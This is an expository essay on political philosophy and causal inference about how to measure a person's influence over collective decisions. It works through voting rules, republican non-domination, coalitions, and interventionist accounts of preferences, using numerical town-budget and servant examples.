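He therefore asks that everyone subject to a political decision have an equal opportunity for informed influence over it, or over the choice of who will make it. The second option allows for elected officials. Residents who elect a manager have much less influence on the budget than the manager, but they can have an equal opportunity to influence who holds the job.

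In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny extended the argument to other social hierarchies. He treats many familiar complaints about corruption, discrimination and undemocratic government as complaints about being another person's inferior. On his account, a person can be superior by having more power, more authority or greater regard that they have not earned. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) asks whether Kolodny has explained why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves, and doubts that his defence of representative democracy is decisive. These doubts matter for influence because the neighbours' complaint about the ten votes is weak if we cannot say what is bad about being an inferior, and equal votes have not removed the hierarchy if elected officials are superiors too. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Kolodny thinks that people who are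 nobody's inferiors are also free, in the sense that no other individual is their master.

### A lottery of rulers and a fair coin

Suppose the town draws one resident's name at random and lets the winner set the budget for ten years. Before the draw, each resident has a one in five chance of deciding the budget alone, so her expected influence is one fifth. The expected budget is 5.4 million. Both figures are the same as when the town averages the five preferences, so expected influence does not distinguish the two arrangements. After the draw, however, the winner has an influence of 1 and the other four have 0 for a decade. Kolodny's reasoning counts against such a lottery despite the equal chances, because people who draw lots to decide who will be the master and who the servants still end up as master and servants.

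Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a milder version called lottery voting, in which everybody casts a ballot and one ballot picked at random decides the question. Saunders considers this democratic and egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome. If the town picks a new ballot for each question, nobody stays in charge. The voter whose ballot is picked doesn't know beforehand that it will be, so other people have no reason to defer to her.

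Even this brief inequality disappears if the town tosses a fair coin to choose between 4 and 7 million. Nobody's preferences then affect the result, so everybody has the same influence, zero. A dictator's subjects also have equal influence with one another, but unlike the town's residents they have a superior, because the dictator has far more influence than they do.

Kolodny's concern with inferiority therefore gives no reason to prefer a vote to the coin. In the first of his 2014 articles, he allows for a standard that requires only equal opportunity for influence and for one that also requires everyone's opportunity to be positive. The reason for wanting some influence must come from elsewhere, most obviously from the results, because the coin is as likely to pick the figure most residents oppose as the one they favour.

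Whoever chooses the options also has influence, even when a coin toss settles which one is picked. If the manager, who wants 9 million, arranges a coin toss between 8 and 9 million, he has largely determined the outcome before the toss.

### Wall's doubts

In "Democracy and Equality" (2007), Steven Wall concluded that the ideal of political equality, on its most plausible interpretations, has no independent force, so anyone who wants to justify democracy must appeal to its results.

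We can test his conclusion with a hypothetical case in which unequal votes produce better decisions. A town gives two votes each to two residents who understand flood defences and one vote each to the other three, and a measure needs four of the seven votes to pass. If each resident is equally likely to favour or oppose a measure, independently of the others, each expert has a probability of 1/2 of deciding the result, and each of the others has 1/4. With equal votes, everybody would have 3/8. If the extra votes led to fewer floods for everyone, a defender of equal votes would have to explain what the town had lost by giving the experts more influence.

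Kolodny could answer that the town now ranks two residents above three. However, *Power and Equality* defends a less demanding ideal of equal status than Kolodny's, which allows unequal power if people can justify the inequality to one another in ways that respect their basic moral equality. Expertise in flood defences might be such a justification. Li (2022) points out that John Rawls, whom egalitarians often follow, was at best agnostic about equal votes. Rawls argued that limits on one person, one vote can be consistent with the principles of justice.

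Wall doubts that decisions should respond equally to everyone's preferences, but this is no objection to measuring influence. Someone who judges democracy purely by its results still needs to know how far decisions respond to people's preferences, since that may affect how good the decisions are.

### Blocs in a committee of five

Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence once we take account of how people actually vote. In a committee of five that decides by majority, each member is pivotal with probability 6/16 if the votes are independent fair coin tosses. Suppose instead that A, B and C always vote together and that D and E always vote against them. Every vote ends 3 to 2. If any one of A, B or C had voted the other way, the result would have changed. If D or E had switched, the majority would have grown to 4 to 1. So A, B and C are always pivotal, and D and E never are.

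| Rule and pattern of voting | Chance that A, B or C is pivotal | Chance that D or E is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority; independent fair coins | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Majority; A, B and C always against D and E | 1 | 0 |
| Majority; the two blocs disagree half the time | 1/2 | 0 |
| Lottery voting; any pattern | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Four votes needed; blocs always disagree, and A, B and C favour half the motions | 0 | 1/2 |

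The large gap in the second row depends on the majority being as small as possible. If two more members joined A, B and C, every vote would end 5 to 2, and nobody could change the result alone. Each member of the majority would then have no more influence than D or E, although D and E would still lose every time.

### Abizadeh on persistent minorities

A persistent minority is a group that loses vote after vote, often for generations. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) argues that strict majority rule can leave members of such a group with less power even when every vote has the same formal weight. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh gives Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples.

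Abizadeh attributes the gap to what he calls the power of numbers. A person has this power when her position in society places her among others who are disposed to help bring about what she wants, even if she has no power over them. Abizadeh counts this as power, where Barry would have called it luck, because her advantage comes from social structures that shape preferences on one issue after another. He also gives partial credit to winning votes that are not pivotal. In a committee of five, a vote for the winning side scores 1 if three members voted that way, 3/4 if four did and 3/5 if all five did. A vote for the losing side scores 0.

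Abizadeh concludes that democratic equality sometimes requires unequal formal procedures, such as federalism, which gives regions some power that a national majority cannot override. The last row of the table shows the effect of a different protection, requiring four votes to pass a motion. D and E can then block motions and are pivotal half the time, but they still cannot pass a motion of their own.

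### Ingham and Kolodny's reply

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test the idea on an extreme case. A jurisdiction has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters, all with equal votes. In repeated referendums on white supremacy, every white voter votes yes and every Black voter votes no. The white voters as a group always decide the result, but no individual voter is pivotal. Partial credit barely distinguishes individual white and Black voters either, since a white voter shares the credit for a yes vote with 2,000,000 others, and a Black voter who switched to yes would share it with 2,000,001.

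This comparison assumes that the other votes would stay the same if one voter changed his. A defender of the power of numbers might reply that a white voter would vote no only if the social causes of his preference had been different, and that this difference would have changed other white voters' minds as well. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it involves inferring changes in the past from a changed event.

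Ingham and Kolodny object that backtracking gives people powers they plainly lack. In one example, Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when he reads a forecast of rain. If we reason that the forecast would have been different had he not prayed, it follows that he can make it rain. In another, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. We could reason that a worker would have voted for the union only if the boss had made no threat, and that her colleagues would then have voted for it too. It would follow that she has the power to bring in the union with their help, which Ingham and Kolodny regard as a cruel joke.

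The definition of an intervention supports them, since an intervention sets one variable and leaves that variable's causes alone. Intervening on the social causes themselves would change the preferences of the whole majority at once, so it would measure the majority's influence as a group, which nobody disputes.

Ingham and Kolodny also describe a committee of five in which voter 1 belongs to a minority that usually loses. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose her. Voters 2 and 3 vote together, siding with her with probability p and otherwise with 4 and 5. If p is 1/4, she loses three votes out of four. But she is pivotal whenever 2 and 3 join her, so her influence is 1/4. Voters 4 and 5 are never pivotal, so theirs is zero. Even on Abizadeh's scoring, she has more power than voter 5 whenever p is above 3/23, provided we do not backtrack.

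They doubt that democracy requires equal influence in this sense. Swing voters have more of it than loyal party supporters, and few people consider that undemocratic. People can also make influence unequal by thinking for themselves. Suppose three voters always vote alike, so that nobody is pivotal. If one of them starts making up his own mind while the other two still vote together, each of those two becomes pivotal whenever he disagrees with them, but he never does. Keeping influence equal would require changing the voting rule whenever somebody became more independent.

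In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) continues to defend the idea that people can have power through their place in a social structure. He argues that someone can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it, and that power need not work through intentional actions. If he is right, a person can have power over an outcome that would be the same whatever she wanted, so sensitivity to her preferences cannot measure that power. Mráz (2023) proposes a position between equal votes and Abizadeh's unequal procedures, in which permanent minorities should have equal status with as little departure from equal power as possible.

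Lottery voting would give every voter in the referendum the same influence, a one in 3,000,001 chance of deciding the result, without unequal votes. The Black voters would win about a third of the time, but white supremacy would still pass the rest of the time.

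## Why responsive rulers may still dominate: the republican objection, 1997 to 2019

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a servant is unfree even if his kindly master gives him whatever he wants. By the sensitivity formula, this servant has an influence of 1 over his own day, but on Pettit's view people are free only if nobody dominates them. One person dominates another, in his account, by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in the other's choices, even without using it.

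Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner were reviving a republican tradition that runs from Machiavelli to Madison. One of its writers, Algernon Sidney, held that a man who serves the gentlest master is as much a slave as a man who serves the worst. This conflicts with the view, associated with Isaiah Berlin, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give the example of nineteenth-century marriage in Britain and America. A wife with a kind husband was better off than a wife with a cruel one, but she could do as she liked only while he remained kind.

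### A model of the kindly master

Suppose the servant would like to stop work at 5 o'clock, and it would suit his master if he worked until 8. Write s for the hour the servant wants and k for the master's attitude, which is 1 if he is kind and 0 if he is not. The finishing time x is then

x = k × s + (1 − k) × 8

If the master is kind and the servant comes to want to finish at 6 instead of 5, work ends at 6, so the servant's influence is 1. If the master is unkind, work ends at 8 whatever the servant wants, so the servant's influence is 0. If the master is kind with probability 0.95, the servant's influence averages 0.95.

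We can compare him with an employee whose contract sets her finishing time halfway between the hour she chooses and the hour her employer chooses. The courts enforce the contract against both sides, so her influence is 0.5 whatever her employer's attitude.

| Attitudes of the master or employer that count | Servant's influence | Employee's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Only his actual attitude, which is kind | 1 | 0.5 |
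| All his possible attitudes, weighted by probability | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The least favourable attitude | 0 | 0.5 |

The servant comes out ahead in the first two rows and the employee in the last. The measures differ in which changes in the master's preferences they count, not in what would happen under each attitude. Pettit's position resembles the last row. He wrote that "improbability of the kind in question here does not make for inaccessibility", meaning that an unlikely interference may still be one the master could carry out at will.

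The result also depends on what we hold fixed when the servant's wishes change. A kind master ranks 5 o'clock first because the servant wants to stop then. If we hold that ranking fixed, as the menus of Basteck and Lojkine do, work still ends at 5 when the servant starts to want 6, so the servant has no power. If we hold the master's kindness fixed instead, his ranking changes along with the servant's. Someone who thinks the servant has no power can therefore get that answer from a test that varies preferences, by treating the master's kindness as his own and so holding his ranking fixed.

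### Influence and control

Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) distinguishes influence from control. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) sets out Pettit's account in detail before attacking it. On this account, you control my power to interfere with you if I can use it only on your terms, in a direction you have the influence to determine. Control therefore requires influence, but you must also be able to keep that influence if my attitude towards you changes.

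Pettit's example is a woman who gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she asks for it one evening, he refuses. Her wishes that evening have no influence on whether she gets a drink, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her own instructions. If he had refused out of irritation or because he thought drinking was bad for her, he would have dominated her.

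The sensitivity test can separate these cases if we change her earlier instructions, not what she wants now. If she had originally told her friend to hand over the key at once, the obedient friend would have done so, but the irritated or disapproving friend would not. The test still cannot distinguish a friend who has to follow her instructions from one who follows them only because he is fond of her.

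Pettit applies the distinction to the state. The law stops citizens from dominating one another, but a state strong enough to enforce the law could dominate them all. In his view, it does not if citizens share equally in controlling it. Equal influence is not enough if they have it only because the government allows it, so they must also be ready to vote, protest, engage in civil disobedience or, in the extreme case, revolt when the government stops responding.

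Simpson points out that Pettit's conditions do not require elections. A government could work out what people want from their search queries, browsing records and social media posts, give everyone's preferences equal weight and follow the result. Citizens would control this government if they stood ready to resist whenever it departed from the procedure. Without that readiness, policy might follow their preferences just as closely, but the government would dominate them as a kindly master does, and so would a benevolent AI system that did the same.

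### Counting interference by its probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that the probability of interference already accounts for what is worrying about the servant's position. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that a person is less free the more likely it is that somebody would prevent him from doing any given thing if he tried, even if he never tries and nobody ever interferes.

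Suppose a master lets his servant stop work at 5 with probability 0.95 if the servant flatters him and 0.4 if he does not. The servant is then quite free to stop at 5, but much less free to stop at 5 without flattering his master. A measure of freedom based only on the finishing time misses this loss, but one based on combinations of actions includes it.

The servant's risk also accumulates over time. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the master turns unkind or that a harsher heir replaces him, the servant's chance of getting through twenty years without either happening is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Kramer adds that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. In practice, someone trying to minimise interference will therefore support many of the same laws as a republican.

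Republicans and their critics still disagree about how free a servant is if his master will almost certainly never interfere with him, sell him or die without arranging to free him, yet declines to free him now. Carter and Shnayderman call this case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic" and accept that such a servant could be virtually as free as anyone else. Republicans say he is as unfree as before. Unrealistic cases are a poor guide to policy, but this one isolates the disputed question of whether the servant's complaint is only about what is likely to happen to him.

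Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans neglect probability. They want protection to make non-interference as likely as possible under each attitude the powerful person might take, however likely that attitude is. We can write a version of the sensitivity measure that follows this idea:

robust influence of i = min over a of E[ influence of i, given that the others have attitude a ]

Here E is the average over everything, such as whether the courts work, except the others' attitude, and the minimum is the value of that average under the least favourable attitude. Suppose a new law lets the servant choose his finishing time and the courts uphold it against unkind masters nine times out of ten. His influence is 1 if his master is kind and 0.9 on average if his master is unkind, so his robust influence rises from 0 to 0.9. His ordinary average rises only from 0.95 to 0.995. Replacing the master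 with an even kinder man would also raise the ordinary average, but not the robust influence.

### Independence from possible constraints

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, took a position between the liberals and the republicans. They agreed with republicans that a person is free to do something only if constraints on it are absent robustly, not just in present circumstances. But republicans do not regard a law as a source of unfreedom if the people subject to it control those who make it, whereas List and Valentini count all constraints, just or unjust. They argued that this keeps the definition of freedom separate from moral judgements about who is entitled to interfere.

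List and Valentini's position depends heavily on which attitudes count as possible. Carter and Shnayderman consider Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife whenever he takes a nap. She never would, but neither would the kindly master interfere with his servant, and in both cases interference requires only one person's decision. If the possibility of interference makes the servant unfree, they argue, it also makes Mark unfree, along with everyone who crosses a road or eats in a restaurant. A republican can reply that the wife could not stab Mark with impunity, but List and Valentini cannot use this reply because they dropped the requirement that makes impunity relevant. They can restrict the possibilities to those close to the actual world, but a change of mind by someone holding a knife seems as close as a change of mind by a master.

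In the dispute over the US Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers after the attacks of September 2001, List and Valentini's example is Joe, a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Carter and Shnayderman contrast him with Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan studying nuclear physics in the United States. Measured by possibility, the act reduces both men's freedom equally, but measured by probability, it reduces Musa's far more. The first measure is needed to find out which powers the act gives officials, and the second to find out who is likely to suffer from them.

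Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, reaches a similar verdict on List and Valentini. He treats every combination of people's preferences as a possible world. A freedom is completely robust if nobody would interfere with it in any of these worlds. The more robust people's freedom is, the less it can cover, and Moen concludes that List and Valentini's freedom as independence is impossible because it tries to avoid this trade-off. He thinks republican freedom might be possible, but finds its demand for protection too vague to be sure.

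### Simpson's coalitions

Simpson argued that republican freedom is impossible even if we ignore knife attacks and other crimes by individuals. In his example, a servant has three masters, and it takes any two of them acting together to interfere with him. In one version, the first master is eager to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help her. Each kind master dominates the servant, because he would suffer interference if she changed her mind. Oddly, the master who wants to interfere does not dominate him, because she cannot change the outcome alone.

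In another version all three masters are kind. No single change of mind would bring about interference, but two would. Simpson holds that the servant still depends on their goodwill and has reason to ingratiate himself with them. His real-world example is a Dalit (a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system) who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. If the villagers have sincerely rejected caste, he can do so safely. But only their own convictions keep them from joining together to attack him, and on Pettit's principles, a kind or moral will is not enough for freedom.

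The argument depends on whether we may change several people's wills at once. Simpson uses Kolodny's test, which changes one person's will and holds everyone else's fixed, as the basic sensitivity formula does. By this test nobody dominates the Dalit. But no single citizen can control a government either, so Pettit's popular control would also disappear and the state would dominate everybody. If we change many people's wills together, the people can control the government, but groups of neighbours can also attack any individual, so some coalition dominates everybody.

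Simpson concludes that people can be free while depending on the self-restraint of others, and that freedom therefore requires civic virtue as well as good institutions. He anticipates the reply that each person has an equal influence on what any group does. But a gang might give all its members an equal say in whether to attack one of them, and that would not make the victim any safer.

### Ingham and Lovett on what groups would do

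Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, answer Simpson with a game in which preferences vary. Person B wants to do something, such as leave the house. Person A values stopping her at v and loses c by intervening, so he intervenes if v is greater than c. He has the ability to frustrate her choice if he would intervene whenever he cared enough about stopping her, and she would then give way. We test for this ability by changing what he wants and seeing what happens to her.

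Now suppose that stopping B takes two people. Each values stopping her at 10 and loses 1 by trying. If both try, each gains 9. If only one tries, he loses 1, so each has reason to stay out if he expects the other to. The pair may therefore settle into never intervening, and would then stay out even if each valued stopping her at a million. In that case they lack the ability, although they could stop her by acting together. Ingham and Lovett call a group with this problem a mere multitude, and they think most collections of strangers are multitudes. The customers in a restaurant could block the door against a newcomer, but nobody will start if nobody expects the others to join in.

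Simpson considers what would happen if the members of a group set out to act together, whereas Ingham and Lovett consider only what would happen if each of them strongly wanted the result. Suppose the Dalit's neighbours all believe that everybody else has rejected caste. Even if every one of them privately changed his mind about caste, none would attack, because each would expect to act alone. If most people in the area support caste norms, bystanders who changed their minds would expect help, so they dominate the Dalit even if they have in fact rejected caste. Ingham and Lovett's answer works less well for the three masters, who presumably know one another and could probably cooperate easily, since only two of them are needed.

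On this account, citizens can control officials because elections, protest and a shared expectation that others will take part turn them from a multitude into a group that can act. This requires citizens to be willing to do their part, so Ingham and Lovett accept much of what Simpson says about civic virtue. But they reject his claim that any group strong enough to restrain a government must be one of countless groups that dominate everybody.

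They also restrict which of A's possible preferences count. Their test is whether anybody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that A did not have the preference, meaning that everyone knew this, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. Someone might want to keep a housemate indoors so badly that he would go to prison for it, but we can ignore this possibility because nobody would behave differently if it were ruled out. A slave owner who has only to cross the lawn and instruct his foreman is different, because slaves who knew for certain that he would never do so would stop trying to please him.

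This test does not rely on the probability that a power will be used. A husband's legal power to forbid his wife to take a job can shape her life even if she is certain he would never use it. Employers who are less certain may not bother to recruit her, and she may not train for work that nobody will offer.

The test may still count too many people as dominators. If it became common knowledge that no stranger would ever commit burglary, people would stop buying locks, which is a significant practical change. Ingham and Lovett apply the test to groups as well as individuals, so strangers as a group would seem to dominate everyone who locks a front door. They say that effective law makes hardened criminals ignorable in ordinary circumstances, but people lock their doors in ordinary circumstances too.

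In the referendum on white supremacy, the majority has no trouble acting together, because each voter only has to mark a ballot. Ingham and Lovett observe that popular control moves discretion from officials to majorities, but leave open whether the majority then dominates those who lose.

### Which objections a robust measure can meet

The kindly master example is consistent with defining influence as sensitivity. The servant's finishing time depends on the servant's wishes, and anyone trying to predict it should know that. But it is a mistake to infer from an influence of 1 that the servant's position is secure. Measuring robust influence corrects this mistake, and the results match republican judgments about both the servant and the employee with the contract.

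Carter and Shnayderman's knife and Simpson's coalitions count against taking the minimum over every attitude other people could conceivably have. Almost everyone's robust influence would then be 0, so the measure could not be used to distinguish a slave from a citizen. The remedy is to restrict the attitudes or weight them by probability, and the choice should depend on the purpose. A servant deciding whether to save for his old age needs to weight them by probability. A legislature deciding what powers masters should have cannot know who the masters will be, so it has more reason to consider what the worst plausible ones would do.

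Even a robust measure of influence cannot define domination, because a person can lack influence without being dominated. A farmer who has to stop work when the light fails has no influence over his finishing time, however kind his neighbours are, but nobody dominates him. To find domination, we also have to ask whether the outcome would follow somebody else's preferences if that person came to care about it. The servant's finishing time would follow the master's preferences, but the hour of sunset would not follow anyone's. Ingham and Lovett's definition of ability applies this test to the powerful person, so it uses the same kind of counterfactual as the sensitivity formula, but for a different person's preferences.

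Control is harder to express as robust influence. In a large electorate each citizen's influence over the government is tiny, and making it robust would not make it larger. If freedom from domination required each citizen to have substantial robust influence over the state, no large country could provide it. Pettit relies instead on citizens sharing equally in control that they exercise together. A measure of robust influence can show whether the group has that control and whether the shares are equal, but not whether an equal share is enough to make a citizen free. Simpson doubts that it is.

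## Whether preferences can be intervened on in a causal model, 2000 to 2023

In every test of influence so far, we have supposed that somebody's preferences change while the rest of the world stays as it was. We asked what Mayor Lee would have planned if the Citizens Action Commission had favoured a larger scheme, and when a servant would finish work if he wanted to stop at 6 o'clock. In practice, a person who comes to want a larger town budget has usually heard or read something, and whatever changed her mind may have changed her neighbours' minds too. Philosophers have worked out what conditions a change must meet before we can attribute its results to one variable, but they disagree about whether a change of preference can meet them.

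### Woodward's four conditions

In *Causality* (2000), the computer scientist Judea Pearl treated an intervention as an operation on a model, like setting a resident's ideal point to 1 and solving for the budget. This leaves open how anyone could bring the change about. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward instead described an intervention as a cause in its own right, I, which changes one variable, X, so that we can find out whether X affects another, Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists his conditions:

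1. I is the only cause of X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The second condition excludes placebo effects, in which patients recover because a doctor has given them something, whatever it was. The third excludes cases where an experimenter checks the air pressure before setting a barometer's needle, since his settings would correlate with storms even though the needle does not cause them.

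In the town, X is a resident's preference and Y is the budget. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the influence of the resident who prefers 9 million, and invites everyone to a talk on flood defences. The talk raises her preference to 10 million and the median resident's from 5 to 6 million, so the budget rises from 5 to 6 million. Dividing the change in the budget by the change in her preference gives 1, but her influence is 0, because she was already above the median. The talk broke the second condition by also changing the budget through the median resident's preference.

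If the talk had persuaded only her, and she had then persuaded the resident at 5, the figure of 1 would be correct, because the fourth condition allows changes on the path from her preference to the budget.

Most ways of changing a preference risk breaking at least one condition:

| Way of changing a resident's preference | What else may affect the budget | Condition at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading her at a public meeting | Her neighbours hear the same arguments | 2 and 4 |
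| Sending her a leaflet because the forecast is bad | Other residents see the forecast | 3 |
| Telling her that the manager wastes money | She also campaigns to have him dismissed | 2 |
| Replacing her with somebody who wants more | The newcomer has different friends and less experience | 2 and 4 |

None of these methods is likely to meet the first condition either, because her income and upbringing will still affect what she wants. The close elections that political scientists use as natural experiments replace the person. A new member of the House brings different policy views, but she also lacks her predecessor's seniority and allies.

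One remedy is to hold the side effects fixed with further interventions. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, gives the example of contraceptive pills, which directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would make no overall difference to the risk. To find the pill's direct effect, we would have to fix whether a woman becomes pregnant and then vary whether she takes the pill. In the town, the researcher could hold the resident at 5 in place, but this would exclude persuasion and would itself be an intervention on a preference.

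### Interventions with side effects

In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that interventions on psychological states are likely to be both "fat-handed" and "soft". A fat-handed intervention changes several variables at once. A soft one influences a variable without removing its existing causes, as when an experiment gives people income on top of what they already earn. Eronen saw no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions with both defects.

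Softness alone does little harm to a measure of influence. Suppose a leaflet adds 1 million to the budget a resident wants, and a researcher decides at random whether to send it. The resident's old reasons still affect her preference, but the researcher can estimate her influence by dividing the average change in the budget by the average change in her preference. Economists call this method instrumental variables. It fails if the leaflet is fat-handed and also affects the budget in other ways, because the estimate then attributes those effects to the resident's preference.

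To correct for such side effects, the researcher would need to know what they were. In the journal version of the paper (2020), Eronen adds that this is difficult because psychological measurements are unreliable. A survey may show that a resident now wants a smaller budget but not that she has also stopped trusting the manager.

Eronen's other objection is that researchers can realistically hold other causes fixed only by comparing groups, and a result for a group need not apply to any of its members. Suppose a researcher sends the leaflet to the median resident in each of 50 towns, chosen at random from 100. The leaflet makes these residents want budgets 1 million higher, and their towns' budgets end up 0.5 million higher on average than those in the other 50. Each of these residents might have an influence of 0.5. But the average would be the same if half of them had an influence of 1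 because their towns follow the median vote, and half had an influence of 0 because their officials ignore votes. The experiment would give a good estimate of average influence, but we couldn't use it to work out how much influence any particular resident has.

The difficulty extends beyond preferences. In *Causal inference on human behaviour*, Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the many factors in people's surroundings and minds that affect what they do.

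Psychologists can sometimes change one mental state fairly precisely. Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* describes experiments in which people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and are later told, falsely, that the hat was red. They then tend to report a red hat. With random assignment and large enough groups, he thinks the difference between groups is probably due to the misinformation. But the colour of a hat has few connections with a person's other beliefs. A resident's view of what the town should spend is harder to change on its own, because it depends on her views about floods, taxes and the town manager's honesty.

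### Changing a mind by giving reasons

John Campbell, a philosopher of mind, objected to the first condition. According to Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, Campbell thinks the interventionist account needs amending before we can apply it to psychology. A "surgical" intervention takes over a variable completely, so a surgical intervention on what someone wants would suspend her ordinary capacity to make up her own mind. One of Campbell's aims in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* (2007) was to explain how reasons can be causes. If they can, then giving someone a reason is a normal way of changing her preference, and an experiment that bypassed her reasoning would provide little evidence about people whose reasoning was intact.

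Suppose a device implants a wish for a budget of 6 million in the resident at 5. Under the median rule, the town spends 6 million, just as it would if she had concluded that the flood wall needed raising. If the residents settled the budget by discussion, the result could be different. A resident with reasons could explain them and answer objections, but one with an implanted wish could not, and might give way when questioned. We want to know how much influence people have when they form preferences in the ordinary way, so it is reasonable to drop the first condition. The others are still needed, because the news about the flood wall may also reach her neighbours, and the budget would then rise partly through routes other than her preference.

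In a later book, *Causation in Psychology* (2020), Campbell argued that we can follow the causes of someone's thoughts and feelings by imaginatively understanding her. The review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell* mentions the steps from Sally's humiliation to her depression and from Billy's thoughts to his decision to accept a job. If Campbell is right, we have evidence about individuals that comparisons between groups cannot provide. A friend who knows the resident well may be able to say whether she would speak up for a larger budget if she came to want one. But the friend could easily be wrong, and cannot tell from understanding the resident how the other four would respond to her.

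### Preferences as patterns of choice

Economists have often treated a preference as a pattern in what someone chooses. In the revealed preference tradition, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, "she prefers apples to pears" means that a shopper takes apples when she could have had pears for the same money. On this view there is no causal arrow from her preference to her choices, because the two are the same thing, so nobody could change the preference and then see whether the choices followed.

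The sensitivity formula still makes sense on this view if the outcome is something other than the person's own choices. In the town, we could merge the residents' preferences with their votes and ask how the budget would change if a resident voted differently. The median rule would give the same result.

Changing a person's preference would not be the same as changing her choices where other people respond to the preference before she chooses. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, the resident who wants 4 million accepts the manager's proposal. If she comes to want slightly more and he knows it, he raises the proposal, and she accepts that too. Her voting record therefore cannot show the change in preference that moved the budget. Adding the choices she would have made if he had offered something else would capture the change, but a pattern of choices that she would make in various circumstances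 is close to what others mean by a preference.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a related view of beliefs and desires. On his view, a system has them if others can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Critics objected that this makes beliefs and desires useful summaries that cause nothing. Eronen replies with the example of Jim, who says he is going to get some coffee. Jane predicts that he will walk to the kitchen, because he wants coffee and believes there is some there. If he believed the kitchen had run out, he would go to the cafeteria instead. His desire would be the same but his behaviour would differ, so the desire cannot simply be the behaviour. Changing his belief or his desire would change where he went, and on the interventionist account that is enough to make each a cause.

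On this account, a preference can be a cause even if a scientist could not find it by examining the brain. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, also argues that psychology explains behaviour by describing how it would have differed if an intervention had altered the person's psychological states. These arguments are consistent with Eronen's doubts about experiments, because a preference is a cause if a suitable intervention on it would change what the person does, even if nobody can carry out that intervention.

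### Causal models of games

When other people adjust to a change in preference, as the manager does, the result depends on what they know. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides causal models for such cases. The models include variables for the players' payoffs but leave their decisions without equations, because no equation can describe what players will do until they have chosen their policies, which are rules for how to act on the information they have.

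They then add a second layer to the model. Every decision has a variable for the rule that governs it, and every other variable has one for the probabilities or payoffs that determine its value. Arrows between these additional variables show what each player takes into account when choosing a rule. For example, a player might choose whatever rule is best for her given the other players' rules. If every player does this, their rules form a Nash equilibrium.

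A pre-policy intervention changes the second layer before the players choose their rules, so they can respond by choosing different ones. A post-policy intervention changes a variable in the game after the players have chosen their rules, and they keep following those rules.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The firm's automated hiring system bases its decisions only on whether an applicant has a degree. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires applicants without degrees. The system could have any rule for graduates in this equilibrium, because no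 applicant has a degree.

Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing. The system still follows the same rule, so the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if it hires graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. Suppose instead that the firm learns, before it sets up the system, that a lottery will send half of all workers to university. A degree is then unrelated to how hard somebody works. Hiring everyone gives the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting everyone gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected payoff is 4.25, which is 5 minus half the average cost of university.

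These two interventions differ in content as well as timing, but we can also work out the effect of the same lottery when the firm does not know about it. If the firm's system rejects graduates and hires everyone else, half the workers average −1.5 and the other half get 5, for an overall average of 1.75, compared with 4.25 when the firm knows. Hammond and colleagues stress that such differences come from what the players know when they choose, not from the order in which they move.

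### A mayor who guesses the median preference

Suppose the town stops voting on its budget and elects a mayor, who sets it at what she expects the median resident to want. She knows that the residents want 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 million, so she spends 5 million. Then the resident who wanted 5 million comes to want 6 million. If the mayor doesn't learn of this, she still expects the median to be 5 million and spends that, so his influence is 0. If she learns of it before she decides, she spends 6 million, so his influence is 1.

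The type of intervention therefore determines whether influence through anticipated reactions counts. The resident does nothing in either case, so any influence he has must work through the mayor's expectations, which a post-policy intervention holds fixed. To apply Nagel's definition to the Citizens Action Commission, we must assume that Mayor Lee would have learned of the change in its members' preferences. Simon's method uses both types of intervention in turn, because the manager learns that the resident has changed her mind only when his proposal fails.

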